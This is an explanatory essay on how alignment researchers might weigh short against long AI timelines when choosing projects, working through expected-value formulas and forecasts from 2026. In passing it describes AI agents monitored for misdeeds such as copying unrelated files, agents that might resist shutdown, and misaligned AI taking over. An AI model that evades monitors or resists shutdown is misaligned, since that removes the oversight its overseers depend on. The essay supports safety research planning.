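# Should alignment researchers give extra weight to long AI timelines?

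## How beliefs about AI timelines enter the choice of research

Alignment is the task of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Many alignment researchers are preparing for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change civilisation dramatically, for example by taking control of the world from humans if it were misaligned. Nobody knows when it will arrive. Some forecasters think it could come within a year or two, while others expect it around the middle of the century. The date matters when choosing what to study, because some alignment research is useful within months and some takes a decade or more to become useful.

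Building a monitor for AI agents is an example of work that can be done quickly. The monitor is a second AI model that reads what an agent does and raises an alarm if the agent tries, for example, to copy files unrelated to its task. A small team can build one for an existing system in months and count how many planted misdeeds it catches. If the next generation of AI works differently, the team may have to start again.

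Agent foundations, the mathematical and conceptual study of what goal-directed agents are and how they reason, is the usual example of research that takes a long time to become useful. One of its problems is to describe an agent that pursues a goal competently but still lets its operators switch it off, even though a shutdown would keep it from reaching the goal. Researchers would have to find a theoretical solution that survives criticism, then apply it in training real systems. This could easily take ten years, and a half-finished theory may be of little practical use.

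A person's AI timelines are a probability distribution over the date at which transformative AI arrives. In conversation, people often give a single year instead, usually the median, by which they think arrival is as likely as not. Short timelines mean arrival within about five years, medium timelines five to ten years, and long timelines more than ten, though writers draw the lines differently. A short-timeline world is a possible future in which transformative AI arrives early, and a long-timeline world is one in which it arrives late.

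### The value of a project across possible dates

The standard way to choose under this sort of uncertainty is to compare expected values. For each date on which transformative AI might arrive, estimate how much good a project would do, multiply by the probability of that date, and add up the results:

V = Σ P(t) × L(t), summed over all possible dates t

Here P(t) is the probability that transformative AI arrives at date t, and L(t) is the project's leverage at that date, meaning the expected good from the project if transformative AI arrives then. The formula works the same way whether "good" means only a lower chance of AI takeover (misaligned AI systems gaining control of the world from humans) or includes other things a researcher cares about.

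Take a researcher who gives transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving within ten years and a 40% chance of arriving later, and who is choosing between the monitor and the theory. With invented units of good, the sums might look like this:

| Project | Leverage if AI arrives within ten years (60%) | Leverage if it arrives later (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 5 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Theory | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |

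The theory is the better choice, even though the researcher thinks it will probably be too late to help. But the monitor becomes the better choice if the chance of early arrival is above about 64%.

Multiply the probability of a timeline by the leverage a researcher has in it, and the product is that timeline's decision weight: how much it should count in the choice. Taking the better project for each case, early arrival has a decision weight of 0.6 × 5 = 3 in the example, and late arrival 0.4 × 10 = 4. More generally, the two weights compare as follows:

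(weight of long) ÷ (weight of short) = (P(long) ÷ P(short)) × (L(long) ÷ L(short))

Here "short" means any timeline that isn't long. For someone who gives long timelines a 20% chance, work aimed at them has the higher expected value only if it would do more than four times as much good in a long timeline as the alternative would do in a short one. At a 5% chance, it would have to do more than nineteen times as much. This shortcut is exact when each project does no good outside the timeline it is aimed at. When a project does some good in both, as the monitor does, the researcher has to go back to the full sum.

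Acting as if timelines are long means choosing research based on the worlds where they are long, because those worlds have more decision weight. A researcher can do this without believing that AI is far off, just as a household can insure against fire without expecting one. The same reasoning can also favor short timelines. Someone who thinks AI will probably take twenty years can reasonably work on the small chance that it takes three, if a contribution would matter enough in that case. Two researchers with identical timelines can therefore disagree about what to work on if they differ over leverage. Several people have tried to estimate both probability and leverage numerically.

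### Forecasts in late 2026

Estimates of the first factor, probability, have been changing quickly. Forecasts from the first half of 2026 include three by individuals: Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*; Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher; and Toby Ord, a philosopher who advises planning for the whole distribution of possible dates instead of one date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a larger sample, surveyed in April and May, of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting events).

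| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI that at least equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% range from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research and development | 25% within about 2.5 years of spring 2026, 50% within 5 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% range from 3 to 100 years away |
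| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | As for the experts | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

These people are not all predicting the same event. The panel's milestone is broad. The system must be on sale, must beat strong professionals on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The panelists estimated when most of their fellow panelists would agree that such a system exists. An AI could be dangerous well before then, for instance if it were brilliant at hacking and research but poor at a few office jobs. The 2050 median is also conditional on the system arriving this century. Including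 the 20% chance that it does not arrive by 2100 moves the date by which the experts see a 50% chance of arrival to roughly the later 2050s.

One person's forecasts can differ by years depending on the milestone. In a recorded 2025 conversation with Erdil, when both were researchers at Epoch AI, Barnett gave a median of 10 to 15 years for economic growth above 5% a year, sustained for a couple of years, but about 20 years or slightly more for growth of 30%. Part of the gap arose because Barnett doubted that AI as good as humans at everything would be enough to produce 30% growth. An alignment researcher needs the date after which new research can no longer change the outcome, and none of the usual milestones marks it exactly.

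In November 2026, several prominent forecasters sharply shortened their AI timelines. The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had deep access to the AI company Anthropic for the assessment. According to Cotra's summary of the findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's AI capabilities advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, and automation by AI is probably the large majority of the reason the faster pace continues.

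Even a doubling of the pace of AI progress alarmed people because, by Cotra's reasoning, it implies a much larger boost to researchers' labour. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Discovering better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these two inputs matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain requires four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the current boost to labour at perhaps tenfold, with wide uncertainty. This is close to the twelvefold boost that Anthropic staff informally report.

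Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, updated their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, and all of them now think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put only even odds on this happening before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a milestone close to the one behind Kokotajlo's 2030 median.

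The finding is better supported than an outside guess because METR's staff saw internal evidence. But METR also disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The group used several methods of extrapolation, and most of them give dates in 2027, but nearly all start from figures about a single company, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an acceleration by November. A miss of that size is a good reason to change one's forecast, but also a reason not to rely too heavily on the repaired model.

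Others moved in the same direction but less far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline.

The panel's much later medians predate all this, and there is some reason to suspect that they lag behind AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs for it, AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The experts' median answer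 was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. Still, underestimating next year's results on software benchmarks does not show that a forecaster is wrong about the last few occupations to be automated, and those largely determine when the panel's milestone arrives.

The choice of research depends heavily on which forecast a researcher uses. Consider a theoretical programme that starts now and needs ten years. Kokotajlo's distribution from earlier in 2026 left about a 24% chance that AI would arrive after January 2037, so the programme would need roughly three times the leverage of its short-term rival to be the better choice. Ord's distribution gives it a better than even chance of finishing in time. The November forecasts would raise the required ratio, perhaps steeply, but Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody substantially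 and deliberately slows AI development. A researcher deciding what to work on needs probabilities that don't depend on that assumption, and any real chance of a pause, by companies or governments, makes later dates more likely.

### Arrival date and takeoff speed

Timelines concern when AI reaches some threshold, while takeoff speed is how fast capabilities rise once AI does most AI research. AI could take over its own development in 2027 and then improve gradually for a decade, or it could do so in 2045 and reach superintelligence within months.

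Forecasters can revise their estimates of timelines and takeoff speed in opposite directions. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made its timelines slightly shorter. In the same update it changed its model to account for developers having to train a new system before they benefit from better software, and takeoff in the model became somewhat slower.

The November evidence bears on both. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats it as a strong reason to expect AI research to become fully automated sooner, and as a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards, in which AI progress keeps accelerating until it yields superintelligence. The second judgement rests on a loop with three links:

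- More capable AI supplies more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than before, because a moderate gain in capability brought a large gain in labour.
- More labour adds to total research effort, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments holds it back. Research has already sped up about twofold without hitting that limit, but the limit could still bite later, so Davidson changes this estimate only a little.
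- More effort produces more capable AI. Here too the evidence is mildly favourable, since some recent progress came from advances simply being easier to make.

If the feedback loop between AI and AI research is strong enough as a whole, progress speeds up even with fixed computing power. But if computing power becomes the constraint, AI may improve at only a moderate pace even if it automates research early.

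This correlation complicates the formula, because leverage at a given date depends on what happens after AI takes over research. Write s for takeoff speed, and the leverage of a project at date t becomes an average over the speeds that are possible then:

L(t) = Σ P(s given t) × L(t, s), summed over all possible speeds s

Suppose a monitor is valuable in a slow takeoff, when people have time to act on its alarms, and nearly useless in a fast one. If AI that arrives early also tends to take off fast, the monitor has less leverage in short-timeline worlds than it would if arrival date and takeoff speed were independent. Evidence like METR's can then raise the probability of short timelines while lowering the monitor's leverage in them, so the decision weight of short timelines grows by less than their probability, or even shrinks.

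## The case for giving long-timeline worlds extra weight

Researchers who act as if timelines are long have two separate arguments for doing so, and they often make both at once.

The argument from slow research goes like this:

1. Some alignment research, such as agent foundations, is of little use until people have worked on it for many years.
2. If AI arrives early, nobody will finish that research in time, so it can only help if AI arrives late.
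3. If AI arrives late, it could help a great deal.
4. So researchers should do slow research and act as if timelines are long.

The argument from hopelessness is about the short-timeline worlds themselves:

1. If AI arrives early, no research that starts now will change the outcome.
2. A possible future in which a researcher's work makes no difference shouldn't influence which work the researcher chooses.
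3. So researchers should choose whatever helps most if AI arrives late.

Anyone who chooses by expected value and accepts the first step of the hopelessness argument has to accept its conclusion. The argument from slow research has a gap. Slow research only helps if AI arrives late, which is a drawback and no reason to prefer it to other work that may help whether AI arrives early or late.

The argument does hold for someone who has already committed to a slow project. That person should plan for AI to arrive late, because choices within the project make no difference if it arrives early. If half a theory is useless, there is no point in rushing to produce one in three years. But whether to take up the project depends on what else the researcher could do.

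### The break-even condition

Suppose a slow project does V units of good if AI arrives late and none if it arrives early. A quick project does f units if AI arrives early and g units if it arrives late. Their expected values are:

slow project: P(long) × V

quick project: P(short) × f + P(long) × g

The slow project is better when the first is larger than the second. Moving the g term to the other side gives the break-even condition:

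P(long) × (V − g) > P(short) × f

The left side is what the researcher gains in long-timeline worlds by choosing the slow project, and the right side is what the researcher gives up in short-timeline worlds. Solved for V, the condition is:

V > g + f × P(short) ÷ P(long)

If the chance of early arrival is 60% and a quick project does one unit of good whenever AI arrives (f = g = 1), then V must exceed 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. A slow project that did twice as much good as the quick one in a long-timeline world would still be the worse choice, with an expected value of 0.8 against 1. For the monitor and the theory in the earlier example, f is 5 and g is 1, so the theory must be worth more than 8.5 units, which it narrowly is at 10.

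So the argument from slow research favors slow work only if the payoff is considerably larger in long-timeline worlds or the argument from hopelessness at least partly holds. If nothing can be done in short-timeline worlds, f is zero and V only has to exceed 1.

This table gives the value that V must exceed when g = 1:

| Chance of early arrival | f = 1 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.1 | f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
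| 30% | 1.43 | 1.21 | 1.04 | 1 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 1.75 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 95% | 20 | 10.5 | 2.9 | 1 |

V already accounts for the risk that the slow project fails. A moonshot, meaning a speculative programme with a low chance of success and a very large payoff, might have a one in fifty chance of working. To reach a V of 2.5, it would have to do 125 units of good if it worked. V is also an average over all the late dates, so a fifteen-year programme has a lower V because it does nothing if AI arrives in year twelve.

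The condition also assumes that a slow project is worthless if it is unfinished when AI arrives. That may be too pessimistic if AI systems could complete the work, as Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025).

### If short-timeline worlds are beyond rescue

A short forum post, *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term*, gives the simplest version of the hopelessness argument. The writer imagines a researcher who believes that AI will probably cause an existential catastrophe in the near term and that no approach can make a near-term catastrophe less likely. Near-term work is then useless by assumption, but a long-term project has some chance of helping, even though a catastrophe will probably cut it short.

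The writer points out that this holds whatever one's AI timelines are. When f is zero, the right side of the break-even condition disappears, along with the probability of early arrival. Someone who gives late arrival a 2% chance should still prefer the long-term project, provided it would do more good than the alternative in that 2% of cases. The conclusion depends only on the second belief, though the first, that catastrophe is probably near, makes it surprising. The writer infers that recruiting researchers, building a research community and doing foundational work all keep some value even for pessimists.

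The writer doesn't accept the premise, though, and says in a note to the post, "I don't actually hold this view". In the main text, the writer grants that some approaches may work in the near term, so funding a variety of projects makes sense. The writer would also rather see people attempt unpromising near-term projects than do nothing.

One commenter objected that nobody could justify being confident that near-term approaches are useless, because people had hardly tried any. The objection is weaker now that more people do near-term work, but a larger number of attempts doesn't show that they all fail.

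A little doubt that short-timeline worlds are hopeless can change the result for someone with very short timelines. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that these worlds are beyond rescue, and thinks the quick project would do one unit of good there if they aren't, so f is 0.1. With a 60% chance of early arrival, V has to exceed 1.15, which is almost the same as under complete hopelessness. With a 95% chance, V has to exceed 2.9, or 10.5 if the researcher is only 50% sure that these worlds are beyond rescue. The post's claim that timelines don't matter is therefore true only when f is exactly zero. A little remaining hope matters most for people who think AI is very near, who are also the most likely to feel hopeless about short-timeline worlds.

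It also matters why quick work would fail. There may be too little time. A monitor that takes three years to perfect is no help if AI arrives in two, but it could still be useful if AI arrives in fifteen, so g doesn't change. Or quick methods may fail because alignment is too hard for them, in which case they probably won't do much good later either. Then g falls along with f, and even a modest slow project could be the better choice.

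*Gearing up for long timelines in a hard world* takes the second view. It argues that if alignment is hard and timelines are short, "we're probably dead whatever we do", so researchers should focus on worlds where alignment is hard and timelines are long. It also argues that findings about today's AI models may not carry over to much more capable ones, because a system that starts to reflect on itself may change the properties that earlier safety results relied on.

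The resulting plan is to develop a theory of what goes on inside advanced AI systems and how it changes as they become more capable. If no such theory appears, the backup is to find a way to use specialised, tightly constrained AI to end the period of greatest danger without understanding its internals in depth. The researcher chose these two approaches because they are unlikely to fail together. Personal fit also influenced the choice to focus on hard, long-timeline worlds, which is sensible but doesn't apply to everybody.

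This reasoning applies only to worlds where alignment is hard. Someone who sees a 30% chance that alignment is manageable even on a short schedule still has an f well above zero, and should use that value of f in the condition.

### Work that helps in 20 or 50 years

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen uses both arguments and adds a third, about how funders behave. Benson-Tilsen argues that people should work on things that would save humanity if AGI comes in 20 or 50 years, as well as on things that would help within ten. The term AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that has enormous effects on the world the way humanity has, by learning how to figure things out and then using the results to build powerful technology.

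In 2023 he gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving in roughly the next 10 to 15 years and a 40–45% chance of arriving in roughly the 45 years after that, with a median around 2075. He stressed that these were very rough guesses. His main reason was that AGI probably requires several deep ideas about intelligence that nobody has had yet. Such ideas tend to depend on one another, so adding people barely speeds things up. He also thought that language models had only fixed, partial concepts, mostly from their training data, and couldn't rework them for new situations as people do.

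Someone with those probabilities needs little argument for slow work. If early arrival has a 10% chance and f = g = 1, V only has to exceed about 1.1.

Benson-Tilsen's timelines are much longer than most forecasts from late 2026. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a dialogue with fellow alignment researcher Abram Demski, he gave a less than 4% chance that the AI companies' current line of work would lead to AGI by 2030. He doubted that automating the laborious parts of AI research would more than double the speed of progress towards AGI, because he thought the crucial ideas come from long struggle and most people never have even one.

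METR's finding that AI capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast doesn't strictly contradict this, because it concerns the kind of work that Benson-Tilsen had set aside as largely irrelevant to AGI. But AI systems have also begun to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades, which makes it harder to argue that they can only rearrange what they have learned, so a researcher today shouldn't rely on Benson-Tilsen's 2023 probabilities.

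His advice about strategy depends less on them. He thinks that if AGI comes within five years, everyone dies, because nobody will have solved alignment well enough by then. He concludes that most people working on alignment should be open to ideas that will probably only help in twenty years, though he doesn't think early arrival is any less likely because of this. He means the advice especially for people who could do nothing useful in a five-year world. For them f is close to zero, even if it isn't for a well-placed engineer at an AI company.

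The third argument would apply even if everyone agreed on timelines and was right about them. Suppose ten funders can each support three projects, and all ten consult the same accurate ranking. The top three projects will be ones that help if AGI comes within ten years, and each funder, deciding alone, backs those three. A project that helps in thirty years but not in ten gets nothing, although it might have made better use of the money than the top project made of its tenth grant. Benson-Tilsen argues that funders need to look at what others are funding before deciding where the next grant would do the most good.

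In the break-even condition, f, g and V should all measure what one additional researcher or grant would achieve. One more person may add little to building monitors if hundreds already do it, while the first few people on a promising slow project may add a lot. Neglect can therefore produce the larger payoff on which the argument from slow research depends.

Benson-Tilsen thinks the neglect also sustains itself. Researchers don't propose slow projects because they don't expect anyone to fund them, and funders see few good proposals but don't mind because they expect AGI soon. In 2025 he still thought that people trying to reduce existential risk put too much emphasis on plans for the next ten years. This is his impression of the field, and he gives no count of grants or researchers to support it. If short-timeline work turned out to be more neglected, the same argument would favor that work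 instead.

He also recommends slow work other than theory. One of his two main suggestions is to enhance human intelligence. If alignment is too hard for people as they are now but not for more intelligent ones, having those people a year sooner would be almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year. The other is to learn to understand AI developers well enough to tell them their work may kill everyone and have them take it in. He calls this "confrontation-worthy empathy" and expects it to be very difficult. Neither suggestion is likely to make much difference if AGI arrives in three years.

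### Why slow work might have to start now

A researcher could accept all this and still postpone slow work, doing quick work while AI may be close and turning to theory in five years if AI hasn't arrived. How much this delay would set back the work depends on whether a later, larger group could catch up. In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord (2014) gave two reasons it might not: serial depth and compounding growth.

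Serial depth is the number of stages that have to follow one another. Builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. In agent foundations, researchers may first need a good definition of an agent, then a precise statement of the shutdown problem, then a solution, then several rounds of criticism and repair, and only after that a way to use the result in training. A simple formula shows what extra people can and can't do:

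time to finish = serial years + (divisible person-years ÷ number of people)

Suppose a programme has 8 years of work that must happen in sequence and 30 person-years that people can divide among themselves. Ten people would need 8 + 3 = 11 years, and a hundred would need 8.3. Increasing the staff tenfold saves less than three years, and the programme would take at least eight years with any number of people.

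Ord was least certain about this effect of all those in his essay. Examples from business suggested to him that serial depth only requires starting a couple of years ahead, and he didn't know how much more time deep research would need.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives a more recent account of the problem. Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, is writing about technological progress in general. Two teams that do the same research produce little more than one, because a second copy of an idea is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can split the work into different tasks and combine the results. Some steps in an experiment also have to wait for earlier ones. More computing power lets researchers run more experiments at once, but shortening each one takes a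 technical advance such as faster chips.

These limits would apply to AI researchers too, though perhaps less tightly. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share code and results at once, so Trammell expects that replacing human researchers with AI could bring a large one-time improvement in how well researchers work in parallel. Researchers have barely studied how quickly the limits would relax after that. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period, to see when extra agents stop helping. Until someone runs such experiments, the eight serial years in the example could be far too many or too few.

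The other reason to start early is that resources can grow. Money can earn returns, and researchers can train others, who then train more. Ord thought that an hour spent building a movement early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He warned that growth eventually levels off, and that growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

A later research note, Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), estimates that the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff, has historically grown 10–25% a year. If that continued, resources would grow to 1.3–2 times their current size in three years, 2.6–9.3 times in ten, and 6.7–87 times in twenty. The range widens because small differences in growth rate compound, and Forethought acknowledges that the movement could fizzle out or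 drift in its values. Even so, the benefit of starting early is much larger if AI takes twenty years than if it takes three. Forethought's examples of work that suits longer timelines include outreach to students and support for junior politicians who may later hold senior office.

Growth in the field is a better reason to recruit and train people now than to do research now. If the field is nine times larger in ten years, it will easily be able to redo any research one person does today, as long as the work can be divided among many people. Only research with many steps that must be done in order still benefits from an early start, because a larger field can't make up the lost years.

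Ord also described an effect that favors waiting, which he called nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help. Someone who works on AI safety for a decade may find that the work addressed the wrong part of the problem, that others would have done it anyway, or that later tools make it easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later. That would reduce a slow project's V from 20 to less than 2, below even the 2.5 threshold. In 2014 he therefore advised concentrating first on growth, training and finding the right direction, and leaving most direct research for later, while allowing for any serial depth.

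He assumed then that most of the danger from AI was 25 to 35 years away. His median is now 2038, twelve years off. Researchers can see the problem more clearly than they could in 2014, so nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait, and growth has fewer years to compound. Both changes make direct research more attractive relative to recruiting than it was when he wrote.

The break-even condition can be adapted to the question of what to do first. Suppose the slow project takes ten years, the quick one takes five, and the researcher intends to do both. If AI arrives after year fifteen, both will be finished and the order makes little difference. If it arrives before year ten, only starting with the quick project helps, and it is worth f. If it arrives between years ten and fifteen, the researcher who started with the slow project has finished it, while the one who started with the quick project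 has only that. The difference is V − g. So the slow project should come first when:

P(years 10–15) × (V − g) > P(before year 10) × f

With a 60% chance of arrival before year ten, a 10% chance between years ten and fifteen, and f = g = 1, V has to exceed 7. That is much more than the 2.5 needed when the researcher can do only one of the two projects. V would have to be even higher if a bigger team could later do the slow work faster. If a team that started in year five could finish in two years, waiting would lose nothing in any long-timeline world. But if short-timeline worlds can't be saved, f is zero, and the slow project should come first whenever V exceeds 1.

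## The case for giving short-timeline worlds extra weight

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) advises people to plan for a wide range of AI arrival dates. He thinks those already working on AI safety probably underrate projects that take five years or more to produce results. Greenblatt commented that he agreed with many of the essay's points but thought most people should focus on short timelines anyway.

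Greenblatt thinks early arrival is fairly likely, with even odds that AI research and development becomes fully automated within five years. He also thinks that work aimed at early arrival has more leverage, and that most of it would still be useful if AI came late. Deferring to other experts wouldn't change his mind much, since it would make his median later but also raise his probability of very short timelines. The counterargument he takes most seriously is that efforts to improve futures in which humans keep control may have more leverage when there is more time.

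In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord agrees that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, and that it prepares for the period when society is least ready. But he rejects the advice to choose only projects that would produce results in the next year or two. The risk that AI arrives before a five-year project is finished might reduce the project's expected value by 20% or even 50%, but having ten times the impact of a shorter project would easily make up for that.

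The dispute is largely about how big the advantages of short-timeline work are. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) restates Greenblatt's case with rough numbers. In its estimate, relative to AI arriving between 2029 and 2036, work has three times as much leverage if AI arrives before 2029 and a third as much if it arrives after 2036. That ninefold gap between the earliest and latest dates would nearly cancel a tenfold advantage for a project that was useful only if AI arrived after 2036. The multipliers come from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and tlevin says "Quite possibly these are totally wrong". They are more useful for showing how large the effect would have to be to offset such an advantage than as evidence of its actual size.

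### Fewer people and fewer years

If AI arrives in three years, the only safety research that can help is what roughly today's researchers finish by then. If it arrives in fifteen, a larger field will have had much longer. Suppose 500 people work on AI safety now and their number grows by 10% a year, the low end of the historical range that Forethought gives for the effective altruism community. They would put in about 1,650 person-years over three years and 15,900 over fifteen. One extra person-year now would be a nearly ten times larger share of the three-year total than of the fifteen-year total. If every doubling of the total raises the chance of success by the same amount, that person-year would do nearly ten times as much good if AI arrives in three years.

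Long-timeline worlds may also get more help from outsiders. tlevin expects many more people, including world leaders, to turn to the problem if there is time. Forethought thinks that governments and philanthropists would then be more likely to deal with takeover risk without today's safety community. Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that the world doesn't yet take a near-term intelligence explosion very seriously, so those who take it seriously have outsized influence.

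This could be true even if Benson-Tilsen is right that slow projects are the neglected ones. The world in which AI arrives in fifteen years may get a lot of safety research in total but very little of a particular kind. If 2% of its 15,900 person-years went to agent foundations, that would be about 320, far fewer than the 1,650 available for all safety research in the three-year world. An extra person-year of agent foundations should be compared with the 320 if the field is a separate problem from the rest of alignment, and with the 15,900 if other research could do the same job. So neglectedness favors short timelines most clearly for people whose work resembles what many others will do later.

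AI safety may also not become steadily less neglected the later AI arrives. A contributor to the discussion thread *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* suggests that AI might arrive very late because of an AI winter, a long slump in progress and investment. By then, people might have lost interest in AI safety and dismissed its researchers as doomsayers.

### Knowing what to prepare for

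Someone preparing for AI in 2028, unlike someone preparing for 2045, can make good guesses about which companies will build it, how they will train it, how much computing power they will need and who will be in government. Ord himself points out that nine years before he wrote, neither large language models nor the transformer architecture they depend on existed.

This is the advantage of avoiding what Ord called nearsightedness in his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. Many people in alignment research, for example, think most of the field's early work was very unlikely to be useful, largely because the researchers didn't know what advanced AI would be like. Greenblatt adds that people aiming at a near date can think about it in a practical, concrete way, which he expects to reduce some biases.

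Today's safety researchers are also more likely to have access to the leading developers if timelines are short. Forethought notes that many of them now work at the leading AI companies or collaborate with them, so a useful method has a fair chance of adoption. On longer timelines, a government project or a Chinese company may be in the lead, and today's researchers would probably have less influence over either.

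In tlevin's view, research aimed at late AI arrival is therefore less valuable, both because more people will eventually work on the problem and because researchers have to guess at conditions that may be quite different from today's. A master's degree loses less of its value, because its holder can wait to see what is needed.

Someone choosing what to do this year has only today's knowledge, which is a better guide to AI that arrives soon. One contributor to the discussion thread suspects that this advantage roughly cancels out, because if AI is far away, researchers know less about it now but have more years to learn. That is a reasonable point about how well prepared the field will eventually be, but it doesn't change what researchers know when they choose this year's work.

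Knowing the political situation isn't always an advantage either. Delaney observes that if the current US administration is unusually unlikely to listen to advocates of AI safety regulation, policy work may have better prospects on a longer timeline. Uncertainty about developers and training methods also matters less for some research than for other research. A monitor designed for a particular kind of AI agent could be useless in 2045, but a theory of why a goal-directed agent would resist shutdown might still apply, if the AI systems of that time are agents in the sense the theory assumes.

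### Where most of the risk lies

Early arrival may also account for a large share of the total risk. If AI arrives early, safety researchers will have had less time, governments will be less prepared, and takeoff may be faster. Delaney calls this argument "firefighting". If the overall chance of catastrophe is fairly low, much of it probably comes from unusually early arrival. The median catastrophe might then happen in a world where AI arrives around the date by which one gave it a 20% chance of arriving.

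Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving later. If the chance of takeover is 40% in the first case and 10% in the second, each case contributes 8 percentage points to a total risk of 16%. The fifth of worlds where AI arrives earliest then accounts for half of all takeovers, as in Delaney's illustration.

The argument weakens as the overall risk rises, because risk cannot exceed 100%. If the chance of takeover is 95% with early arrival and 80% with late arrival, only 23% of the worlds that end in takeover have early arrival.

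A high risk doesn't by itself show that research can reduce it. Greenblatt thinks that most kinds of work have more leverage in riskier worlds, but says this depends on his views about the level of risk and about which work is most useful. One simple assumption is that a piece of research lowers the odds of takeover by the same proportion in every world. Here is what a 10% cut in the odds would do:

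| Overall risk | Risk if early | Reduction if early | Risk if late | Reduction if late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly low (16%) | 40% | 2.5 points | 10% | 0.9 points |
| Very high (83%) | 95% | 0.5 points | 80% | 1.7 points |

In the low-risk case, the research does nearly three times as much good if AI arrives early as it does if AI arrives late, while in the high-risk case late arrival is better by a factor of over three. Delaney calls the reasoning behind the high-risk result "playing to your outs". Someone who expects catastrophe should put effort into the worlds that still have a reasonable chance of avoiding it, which may be the ones with more time. Whether the model supports Greenblatt or his opponents therefore depends on how dangerous AI is.

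Even in the low-risk case, concentration of risk isn't enough to give early arrival the greater decision weight. Late arrival is four times as likely in the example, so its weight is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, against 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 for early arrival. Neglectedness or predictability would have to raise the weight of early arrival by another factor of about 1.5 to close the gap.

### Usefulness if AI comes late

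Greenblatt expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer well to longer ones, and thinks work aimed at long timelines tends to transfer less well to shorter ones. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside AI models, could help whether powerful AI is three years away or fifteen. So could domestic AI regulation and rules for how AI companies manage their most powerful systems. Teaching high-school students about AI safety, running for local office in the hope of reaching national office, or moving abroad to gain citizenship in a more influential country would achieve much less in three years.

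A change in how developers build AI is the main counterexample. If researchers spend five years learning to interpret language models and companies then switch to a very different design, much of what they learned may be useless. Slower, more general research could remain more useful after the switch.

In the break-even condition from the argument for slow research, transfer determines g, the good that a quick project does if AI arrives late. At a 60% chance of early arrival, the threshold for a slow project is 2.5 units with full transfer, as that argument assumed, and 1.5 with none. At a 20% chance, the thresholds are 1.25 and 0.25. Transfer is therefore a fairly small part of the case for quick projects if someone expects AI soon, but most of it if they expect AI late.

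Quick work could also do harm in long-timeline worlds, which would make g negative. A commenter replying to Greenblatt argued that companies such as Anthropic use short timelines to justify building the most advanced AI themselves, to make it safe, and that they then speed up everyone's progress. Greenblatt had allowed for some downsides in longer timelines but thought they were usually small. The objection is serious for someone considering a job that advances AI capabilities, but much less so for someone building a monitor.

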